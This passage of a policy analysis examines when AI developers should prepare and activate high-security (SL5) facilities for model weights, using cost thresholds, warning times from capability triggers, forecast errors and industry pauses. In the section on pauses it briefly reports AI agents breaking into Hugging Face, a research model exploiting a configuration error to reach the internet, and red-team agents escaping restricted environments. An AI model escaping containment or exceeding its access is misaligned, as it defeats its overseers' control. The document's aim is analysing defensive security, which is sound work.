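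Interested parties can also influence the other numbers. A security vendor has reason to exaggerate the loss from an unready year and the time a project takes, and a finance department the saving from postponement. Most of these numbers, though not the loss, are easier to check than a forecast about AI, because interest rates, guards' wages and construction schedules are ordinary business facts. If a developer's unbiased estimate of the ratio were 20 percent instead of 5, the board in the example would need to give the companies' forecasts roughly a one-in-three chance of being right before it started, and the forecasters' track record, which a later section examines, would matter a great deal.

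## The case for preparing now and deciding later

The start rule treats the secure facility as a single $10 billion purchase, so a board has to accept or refuse all of it based on one forecast. Large projects rarely have to be approved all at once. Settling the requirements, designing a building and negotiating with a chip vendor take a long time but cost little compared with construction. A developer can do steps like these now and wait for a trigger before starting the expensive or disruptive ones.

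People who work on AI security call this optionality. The developer has done enough in advance to switch a safeguard on quickly, but hasn't switched it on. The lead time that remains is the activation time. With $A$ for activation time, the unready period becomes

$$U = \max(0,\ A - W).$$

If the facility takes three years to build, an unprepared developer with twelve months of warning will open it two years late. If preparation has cut the remaining work to six months, the developer can spend the first six months checking that the warning sign is real and still finish on time.

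### Six months from decision to SL5

The SL5 Task Force has made this kind of preparation its mission. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, it says it wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. Its page at IST gives a range of three to six months.

According to the Task Force, the buildings would take too long to construct after the decision, so they must be finished beforehand. The developer can then use the six months to move the weights into their enclaves, cut outside connections and change how people work.

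Those changes are a good reason not to run at SL5 before it is necessary. Inside the enclaves, the Task Force forbids interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once. In *Security*, Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. She also called it an open question whether a company could keep serving its models at SL5.

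Thiergart said in the same talk that the country was not on track to have the option. Her team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, an AI safety research training programme.

### Nevo's three stages

Nevo's programme would create the same option for the whole industry. It would start with a feasibility study, move to small pilot sites, and end with the construction of full-scale facilities owned by the government. The study would check whether builders could convert existing government and commercial sites, and would work out construction requirements and legal authority. The pilots would test the technology, train staff and handle sensitive work for government clients, so they would be of some use even if nobody built the full version.

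The government could stop after either of the first two stages, before spending the tens of billions that the last one needs. Nevo says optionality "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". That is plausible for the first two stages, since the companies could keep working as before, though the programme would compete with them for scarce security engineers. His claim doesn't cover activation, which would slow the companies down.

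Parts of the first two stages have begun. Guo and Tomlinson's draft contains the kind of gap analysis a feasibility study would need, but only for the computing environment. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility, similar to Nevo's pilots, that runs trained models but doesn't train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes (devices that let information flow in only one direction), and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

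RAND says that developers can build such a site today with proven technologies. This is a large change from 2024, when it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but the new claim covers a much narrower task. The site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. So far the claim is only about a design, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

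Even one small site would fix a weakness in the pause clause. Under METR's original proposal, the model that sets off the trigger stays behind inadequate security throughout the pause. A developer with a secure pilot site could move the model there and stop training more capable ones until the full facility opened. The pilot would be much less useful for automated AI research, the Task Force's main reason for wanting SL5, because research requires constantly running new code and the site's software is fixed.

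### Sorting the safeguards

How much a developer can prepare depends on the safeguard.

| Group | Examples | What early work achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Useful whatever happens | Fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access | Protection now, against ordinary thieves as well as states |
| Preparable | Designs, sites, supplier contracts, a pool of vetted staff | A shorter activation time at modest cost |
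| Not preparable without most of the cost | The finished building | A short activation time, but only after paying for nearly everything |

The measures in the first group are often called no-regret measures, because they would be worth taking even if the dangerous capability never appeared. Most of the urgent measures RAND listed in 2024 are no-regret measures. Extra copies of the weights are a risk because security teams guard them less carefully or don't know they exist. RAND gives the example of an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who kept personal records of 17.5 million people on a laptop that was stolen.

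Fist and colleagues apply a similar test to government policy, favoring measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Postponing a safeguard that passes this test saves nothing on balance, so the threshold in the start rule is zero and the developer doesn't need a forecast.

However, a developer could come to regret some versions of these measures. Removing access from people who never use it has almost no downside, but limiting access to the low tens of people, as some of RAND's interviewees wanted, could change how a whole research department works. A developer might reasonably wait for the trigger before doing that.

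Most of the work that can be done in advance consists of decisions and agreements. The Task Force wants contracts for AI chips to require the security features and let the buyer test a sample before accepting delivery. A developer that is already buying chips can ask for this at little extra cost, if the vendor agrees. Thiergart considers government clearances too slow, so the pool of staff would have to come from private vetting. The standard allows provisional access during vetting, with extra controls, which would help if the pool turned out to be too small.

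A site with a grid connection is especially worth preparing because an ordinary data centre could use it too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that the time it takes to get power matters most. It estimates that a one-year delay in operation costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. This is also a reason not to disrupt sites already under way, since by the same estimate a developer that held up two sites of that size for a year to rework their security would lose more than $1 billion.

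AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, suggests that companies should perhaps concentrate first on tasks that AI will not speed up much and on tasks that make later security projects automatable. Negotiating with a chip vendor is an example of the first. The second might include writing an exact specification of what the software near the weights may do, so that AI systems can later rewrite the code and check it against the specification.

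In the invented 38-month schedule, hardening the software takes twelve months and the final installation and testing takes four. A developer that had finished everything else could leave both until the trigger and still activate the safeguard within six months, provided AI had by then cut the hardening to two months. This is a gamble, partly because the AI system best able to do the hardening might be the one the developer needs to lock up. The advice also rests on what the blog's author describes as impressions from conversations with security people, and the author disclaims knowledge of the details, including which work to put first.

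### The $10 billion example in two stages

Suppose $1 billion of the facility's $10 billion cost goes to preparation and $9 billion to activation, and that activation takes six months of the three years. As before, postponing spending saves 10 percent of it a year, and each year of being unready costs $20 billion. Preparation and activation now have separate thresholds.

Postponing preparation for a year saves $0.1 billion, so the developer should start preparing when the chance of needing the facility within three years reaches 0.5 percent. Postponing activation saves $0.9 billion a year, so the developer should activate when the chance of needing the facility within six months reaches 4.5 percent. The two thresholds add up to the original 5 percent, but the decision to activate now depends on the chance of needing the facility in the next six months instead of the next three years.

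In the earlier example, the sceptic put the chance that the safeguard would be needed within three years at 8 percent, and the other executive put it at 60 percent. If the annual chance is constant, those estimates imply chances of about 1.4 percent and 14 percent within any six months.

| Decision | Chance needed to go ahead | Sceptic | Other executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole facility at once | 5 percent within three years | 8 percent: builds | 60 percent: builds |
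| Preparation | 0.5 percent within three years | 8 percent: prepares | 60 percent: prepares |
| Activation, once prepared | 4.5 percent within six months | 1.4 percent: waits | 14 percent: activates |

The executive who expects the capability gains little from the split, because the company would activate as soon as preparation finished. The sceptic gains a lot, because the single-purchase rule meant supporting a $10 billion building that would probably stand idle. With the split, the company spends $1 billion and keeps the other $9 billion until the estimate rises.

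The preparation threshold assumes that the developer will get at least six months of warning and will act on it. If the need arrived with no warning, a prepared developer would be unready for six months, at a cost of $10 billion, and an unprepared one for three years, at a cost of $60 billion.

Preparing is also easier to justify than building the whole facility early when the assumed loss is smaller. If the developer bears only a tenth of the $20 billion, the sceptic refuses to build the whole facility but still prepares, because the threshold for preparation rises only to 5 percent. Activation would then require a 45 percent chance of need within six months. If the $20 billion is a single loss that strikes as soon as the need arises, the sceptic again declines to build the whole facility early but still prepares, because delaying preparation by a year would save $0.1 billion and add about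 $0.5 billion of expected loss.

Preparing also strains a budget less than building does. A company facing ten unrelated dangers could prepare for all of them for the price of one finished facility.

### If construction takes longer than six months

The example assumed that the last $9 billion of work fits into six months. Judging by the invented schedule, that assumption seems to be the weak point. The table shows how much time the longest remaining chain would take after different amounts of preparation.

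| Finished before the decision | Activation time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 months |
| Requirements, building design and the agreement with the chip vendor | 28 months |
| The same, plus finished chips, vetted staff and hardened software | 22 months |
| The same, plus the shielded building | 4 months |

Only the last row meets the six-month goal, and it requires the developer to have already paid for the building. A developer that has prepared everything except the building needs 22 months. If it gets six months' warning, the facility opens 16 months late, at a cost of about $27 billion.

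The sceptic no longer has a reason to wait either. Activation still costs $9 billion and is still worthwhile only if the chance of needing the facility exceeds 4.5 percent. But the relevant period is now 22 months, and the sceptic would put the chance of needing the facility in that time at 5 percent. The sceptic should therefore start building as soon as preparation is complete. On these figures, holding back the $9 billion makes sense only if activation takes less than about 20 months.

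The developer could instead move construction into the preparation stage. If construction costs $7 billion (also an invented figure), preparation costs $8 billion and its threshold is 4 percent, close to the 5 percent for the whole facility. The developer could still decide later whether to finish, but only after paying four-fifths of the full price.

A possible solution is to put the slow features into a data centre that the developer would build anyway. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and that some must be included then. Suppose the shielding and layout add $1 billion to the cost of an ordinary data centre. The developer could run it normally for years and convert it when the trigger fired. Preparation would then cost $2 billion, and the threshold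 would be 1 percent.

The converted site might not be trustworthy, because thousands of unvetted builders, technicians and suppliers might have passed through it, and an intelligence service could have planted devices at any point. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that "security can't be bolted on later". It calls for "a bold bet" now on a new data centre, secure from the ground up, with counterintelligence work against rival states from the start. If that is right, the developer can't avoid paying for a dedicated building, and must again decide whether to do so on the basis of a forecast. Nobody has tested a conversion of this kind. Nevo's feasibility study would look at converting existing sites, and could help to settle the question fairly cheaply.

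### Preparation that goes stale

A developer might wait years before deciding, and some of what it prepared would lose value in the meantime. Top-level staff are due for fresh screening every 13 months, so a pool held for five years would need four further rounds. The Task Force also wants companies to review the sensitivity of every job each year. Staff at higher levels must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs and on work after leaving the company. People who would put up with this when the danger is obvious may resent it while the danger is hypothetical.

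Designs also go out of date. A building designed for one generation of chips may have the wrong power and cooling for the next, and the standard may change.

The developer can count renewal as part of the cost of preparing. Suppose keeping the $1 billion of preparation current costs $0.3 billion a year, on top of the $0.1 billion saved by postponing it. The threshold for preparing now then rises from 0.5 to 2 percent. The sceptic who puts the chance at 8 percent should still prepare, but someone who puts it at 1 percent should not. Renewal costs also affect the order of work. A site and its grid connection keep their value for a long time, so they can come first, while vetting a large pool of staff makes more sense later.

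### Options that nobody uses

A developer may also prepare safeguards and never use them. If the capability never arrives, the company has wasted the cost of preparation. The more serious possibility is that the capability arrives and the company still doesn't activate the safeguards. AI Lab Watch expects SL5 to slow development and make a company that adopts it alone less competitive, and it points out that published safety policies explicitly allow companies to abandon their plans. Preparation doesn't remove the temptation to do so, and it postpones the hardest decision until the model is most valuable.

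Preparation does make the decision less painful, though, and would ease the pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. A company that can activate its safeguards in six months has much less to lose by admitting it has crossed a threshold than one that needs three years. A company could also settle in advance who will decide and on what evidence. Nevo leaves open whether the government would eventually require companies to adopt the tools, pay them to do so or leave them to choose.

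An option that nobody has rehearsed may not work. A developer could move a harmless model into the secure site, cut the connections and time how long its researchers take to resume work. That measured activation time would replace the six-month goal. Nevo also wants the government to attack important AI systems every quarter in live exercises, sometimes starting with an insider's credentials, and a prepared site would be a suitable target.

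### Still a bet on a forecast

Preparation is also a bet on a forecast, though a smaller bet. The 0.5 percent threshold comes from an invented loss of $20 billion, and a company that rejects that figure might set the threshold ten times higher. But a low threshold lets people with very different forecasts agree on a first step, which was the original appeal of if-then commitments. A constant annual chance of about one in 600 is enough to reach 0.5 percent over three years.

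The disagreement returns at activation, but a six-month activation time puts the trigger much closer to the danger. In the earlier illustration, where danger comes at a time horizon of 160 hours and the doubling time is four months, the trigger is 19 minutes for a three-year project and about 57 hours for a six-month activation. With the invented one-in-ten chance that progress stalls at each doubling, capabilities would reach the danger level 85 percent of the time after the later trigger and 39 percent after the earlier one.

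But METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, so no one could currently use that test to tell when a model had reached 57. A prepared developer needs only six months of warning, but that warning has to come from tests of models that are already close to dangerous.

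## How much warning triggers and forecasts have given

Each of the four answers depends on an assumption about warning time, and by December 2026 there was a short public record to check those assumptions against. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced five times that a model had reached a dangerous capability level, or that they could not rule this out.

### Five triggers in sixteen months

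| Date | Trigger | Public notice beforehand | Had the developer confirmed the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 | About three months | No, a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's "high" level in biology, with ChatGPT agent | One month | No, a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's "high" level in cybersecurity, with GPT-5.3-Codex | Two months | No, a precaution |
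| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI "cannot rule out" the "critical" level in cybersecurity, for Astra | None for this level | No, a precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI declares Astra "critical" in cybersecurity | 25 days | Yes |

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. It said in its announcement that it had acknowledged three months earlier, when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that near-future models might need them. It also said it could remove the safeguards if Opus 4 fell below the threshold.

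OpenAI gave its first notice on 18 June 2025, when it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the high level. It gave its second in December, when it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan as though each new model could reach the high level in cybersecurity. It pointed to capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on them in August, and a newer model scored 76 percent in November.

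These notices all proved right within three months, but the company that gave the notice also decided when to take the precaution, so it was partly predicting its own behaviour.

Nobody outside OpenAI had comparable notice of the critical level, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, from tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's first model at the level below was then six months old.

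The December post was about the lower level, but a generous reader could also count it as the first sign of the higher one, which gives eight months of warning. A developer that had started a three-year facility on the day of the post would open it 28 months after the August announcement. Even RAND's list of urgent measures, which takes about a year, would have been finished four months after the announcement. OpenAI's framework does not require a secure facility at the critical level, so the comparison shows only how short eight months is next to the time the slow safeguards take.

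The time between two levels is a rough measure of warning, and it depends on how far apart the developer sets the levels. It can overstate the warning when a developer assigns the first level early as a precaution. If the February model was not really at the high level, the true gap between high and critical was shorter than six months. It can also understate the warning, because a company may see a sign well before it tells anyone. OpenAI tests its models during training to get regular snapshots of what they can do, and Anthropic's technical report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), confirms that the company began putting the safeguards in place while its latest model did not yet require them.

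The most generous measure of a trigger's warning time starts when the company first wrote the level down. By that measure, OpenAI had 32 months between publishing its framework in December 2023 and the August announcement, four months less than the three-year project needs. Anthropic had 20 months, from its first policy in September 2023 to May 2025. Its case also gives some evidence on lead times, which are otherwise poorly documented. After at most 20 months of work on the safeguards, Anthropic had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which is one of RAND's slow measures, was still "preliminary".

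### The trigger for automated AI research

The SL5 Task Force wants its safeguards in place for a different capability, the automation of AI research. It is unclear whether that capability has reached a trigger. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published the results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still direct the work.

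Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy and thought the company had already crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors). This is one person's reading. In February, Karnofsky had reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. If this is one of the thresholds he meant and Cotra is right, Anthropic crossed it in nine months or less.

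Outsiders can't check the evidence of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic for themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The models behind the acceleration were also unreleased. Anthropic finished training the first of them in July, and the public learned about it roughly four months later. A government or rival company that waits for a public sign has to subtract such delays from its warning time.

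### How far the forecasts missed

Nobody can yet check a forecast that general AI will arrive in a distant year. Forecasts of the rate of progress are easier to test, because people can compare them with the next few models within months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long human experts need for a set of hacking tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. It did not know whether the two models marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

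AISI had checked that its February estimate did not depend on any single model. With any one model left out, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The next two models still broke the trend. The check measured only how well a line fit past results, so it could not detect later changes.

A revision like AISI's can quickly use up a developer's slack. Suppose that in November 2025 a developer thought models were six doublings from a danger. At 8 months per doubling, it would have had 48 months and could have put off a three-year project for a year. In February, the revised estimate would have put the danger 28 months after November, leaving 25 months. Even if the developer had started the project immediately, it would have finished 11 months late.

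The table repeats this calculation for other estimates. Each row assumes a planner expected the danger in 36 months, the facility's lead time, and shows when it would arrive if the second figure were right.

| Estimate the planner used | Estimate that replaced or contradicted it | Danger arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025: doubling every 8 months | AISI, February 2026: 4.7 months | 21 months |
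| METR's old test suite: doubling every 165 days since 2023 | METR's new suite, January 2026: 131 days | 29 months |
| A forecast that AI would speed up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR at Anthropic: 1.9 times | 22 to 25 months |
| AISI, February 2026: 4.7 months | Lyptus Research, hacking since 2024: 5.7 months | 44 months |

The estimates in the second row changed because METR replaced some of its tasks and re-estimated the same models, not because of new information about them. METR reports that its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Mowshowitz cites the forecast in the third row to show how many people the report surprised. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecaster, since METR attributes most, but not all, of the 1.9-fold increase to AI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling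 every six months, safety researchers find* describes how Lyptus, a safety research firm, used METR's method with ten security professionals. Lyptus used a 50 percent success rate and AISI used 80 percent, so the definition may explain some of the difference.

The forecast errors range from 15 months too late to 8 months too early. They are large relative to a three-year lead time, but smaller than the 28-month delay a developer would have faced by waiting for OpenAI's December notice. Even a forecast as bad as AISI's first would have been a better guide to when to start building safeguards, provided the developer believed it.

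### The scenario that was too slow and too fast

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI systems automate AI research within a few years. In November 2026, two commentators compared the scenario with new evidence and disagreed. Mowshowitz thought METR's findings at Anthropic showed that AI progress was several months ahead of the scenario. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thought progress was falling further behind it every month.

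Mowshowitz relied on benchmark scores, while Naam used records of how agents perform on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give them. OpenAI published the most detailed figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

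These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the success rate falls smoothly from nearly 100 percent on short tasks to nearly zero on long ones. A curve of that shape through OpenAI's two points for March reaches 50 percent at about 50 minutes, and the October curve reaches it at a little over two hours. The time horizon therefore doubled about every five months, fairly close to the four months that METR's tests suggest. This is only an indication, because two points are too few to fit a curve reliably and the March estimate extrapolates well beyond them.

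The time horizon on real work differs from METR's estimates more in level than in growth rate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February. Even if OpenAI's October agents would have done no better than that on METR's test, their horizon on real work was more than two doublings lower, or about ten months of progress. METR expects a gap like this. It explains in its notes on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

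Naam's strongest evidence is his finding that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's own results show a milder version of the same pattern. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, the 50 percent horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes.

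Whether a developer should watch METR's 50 percent or 80 percent time horizon depends on the danger. Someone using a model to break into a computer system can often try again after a failure, so a 50 percent success rate is dangerous enough. Handing over a research programme takes more reliability, because mistakes accumulate and somebody has to find them. A developer that planned its SL5 facility around the 50 percent horizon might therefore build it earlier than automated research requires, while one that used the 80 percent horizon might build it too late for cyberattacks. Naam makes the stronger case about how good agents are now, but his data do not show a slowdown large enough to make a three-year project safe to postpone.

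### Where the tests run out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs some tasks that the model fails. Once the model succeeds on nearly everything, the fitted curve no longer crosses 50 percent within the range of the tasks, and the estimate depends on guesswork about longer tasks. METR added its warning about results above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the same day it added Claude Mythos Preview.

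AISI reached the same point at about the same time. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too when AISI lifted the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable, but those results understate what an attacker with more money could do. In its simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

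Estimates become imprecise before they reach the ceiling. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The top of that range is 3.5 doublings above the bottom, or about 14 months of progress at a doubling every four months. For Claude Opus 4.5, which was further from the ceiling, the same calculation gives about eight months.

If the danger level is 160 hours, as in the earlier illustration, progress from 16 hours to that level would take about 13 months at a doubling every four months. The developer would have no trustworthy measurement for the last year before AI reached that level.

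Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but frontier models outgrew METR's enlarged suite 14 weeks after its release on 29 January 2026. METR took another 28 weeks to publish its next update, and during that time its public tracker had no entries for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to test every notable model. Longer tasks also cost more to calibrate. A 160-hour task occupies one skilled person for a month, so timing three people on one task takes three months of paid work.

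On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress stayed exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but models did worse on others. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. This modestly supports the view that automated research will arrive later than the charts suggest. It also gives developers a possible leading indicator, since a test that all current models fail still has room to measure improvement.

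William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early-trigger calculations assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes about as long as the last. Models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may have made the trend look faster than it was. But the trend did not slow afterwards. The horizon doubled about every 3.4 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour, February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, a year later).

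ExploitBench, the standard test of whether models can write attacks for known flaws, was no longer informative when OpenAI assessed Astra. Astra scored 100 percent, and OpenAI worried that it had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. The finding that Astra was critical drew on both the expert work and the benchmarks.

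When a model has maxed out a test, the result shows that the model is above some level, but not how far it is from the next level. The developer can take precautions, as OpenAI did on 7 August, to avoid declaring a danger too late. But it still gets this warning only after a model that might be dangerous exists. Models can also change between tests. No model got through AISI's second simulated network until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that tested only new models, and not new versions of existing ones, could have missed this change.

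### What record would settle it

Five announcements from two companies are too few to show how much warning developers usually get. For each threshold, a useful record would include the day someone inside the company first saw a sign, the day its leaders accepted it, the day the model finished training, and the days work on each safeguard began and ended. The warning time runs from the leaders' acceptance to the end of training, and the lead time runs from the start to the end of work on a safeguard. Outsiders can currently see little more than the announcement.

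The record would also have to include thresholds that the company expected to reach and didn't. Companies announce triggers that fire, but have no reason to publicise signs of a threshold they then didn't reach. Without those cases, nobody can say how often an early trigger would have led a company to construct a building that stood idle, and that risk is the main objection to early triggers.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies estimate when they expect to pass their next risk tier, and these estimates would provide much of the rest. Companies have less reason to keep an estimate private once its date has passed or a model has reached the tier. If regulators then published the estimates with the actual dates, outsiders could see after a dozen or so thresholds whether companies' forecasts typically miss by three months or by two years. A typical miss of a few months would support starting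 work on safeguards when a forecast calls for it. If warnings regularly lasted longer than the slowest safeguard takes to build, that would support waiting for a capability trigger.

Comparing companies requires a shared measure. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed common capability thresholds for the industry, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Task suites can run out of hard tasks, whereas perplexity can keep improving until the model reaches the limit set by the unpredictability of the text.

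The measure has serious weaknesses, however. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody outside can verify them, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the proposal, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Somebody would also have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which danger. That requires the same dated record of what models could do, so a developer that wants to rely on the measure in 2028 would have to start logging perplexity and capabilities now.

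## Whether a developer can pause, or pay for security, alone

A short warning does little harm if a developer can stop for as long as its safeguards take to build, and none if somebody has already paid for them. Both depend on what a company can do while its rivals carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work on safety grounds in 2026, which provides some evidence about pausing.

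### Pauses that lasted weeks

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pauses OpenAI began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and checked each piece of work before letting it resume. It halted reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

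Work on Astra had to meet the strictest of the new security requirements. On 18 August OpenAI was still blocking a significant number of Astra workloads until engineers could move them to environments that met those requirements. It moved safety and alignment research first.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and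 OpenAI fixed the problems they found before resuming training.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed its next model by six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal technology blog Tech Trenches, cites Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

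| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models planned for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |
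| Anthropic | Release of Mythos, though not its development | About four months |

Each was a matter of weeks or months, while the slowest safeguards take years to build.

The training pauses were short partly because the repairs were quick. OpenAI's engineers had to isolate systems, patch software and extend monitoring, which a large company can do in weeks. Nobody had to wait for a building, a new chip or a change in employment law. These cases show that a developer will pause when it can foresee finishing the work. They are weaker evidence that it would refuse a longer pause, since neither company has yet faced one that its own engineers couldn't end.

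The pauses were also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research continues during Anthropic's delay and will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches points out that the products kept shipping, with new Anthropic models on 22 September and 9 November.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. The blog's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But it also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. Because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, the author accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

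### How much time a lead buys

A company can pause without falling behind for about as long as its lead over the nearest rival. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces Amodei's estimates of these leads, which are a few months between American companies and rarely more than 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

A developer with a lead of $G$ months that pauses for $U$ months while its rivals keep their pace ends up $U - G$ months behind. With a three-month lead and a two-year pause, the length of the unready period in the earlier illustration, it restarts 21 months behind. If time horizons double every four months, the leading rival's models can by then handle tasks about 38 times as long as the paused developer's models can. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the paused developer could keep doing small-scale research and learn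 from what others publish. However, it could also lose customers, investors and staff during the pause.

### Escape clauses

Companies foresaw this problem and wrote exceptions into their policies. According to Painter, the early work on such policies included an escape clause for a developer that thinks the risk from AI is intolerably high whatever it does, and that stopping would make things worse. The developer could continue, but would have to notify the authorities, press for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. Painter said in 2025 that companies still needed to settle what counts as pressing for intervention, and that questions about the clause had become more common since the Chinese company DeepSeek's models appeared.

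AI Lab Watch quotes the clauses that three companies adopted, as they stood before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite:

- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.
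- Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. In return it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.
- Google DeepMind needs no particular event. Whether it adopts its own recommended measures "may depend" on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

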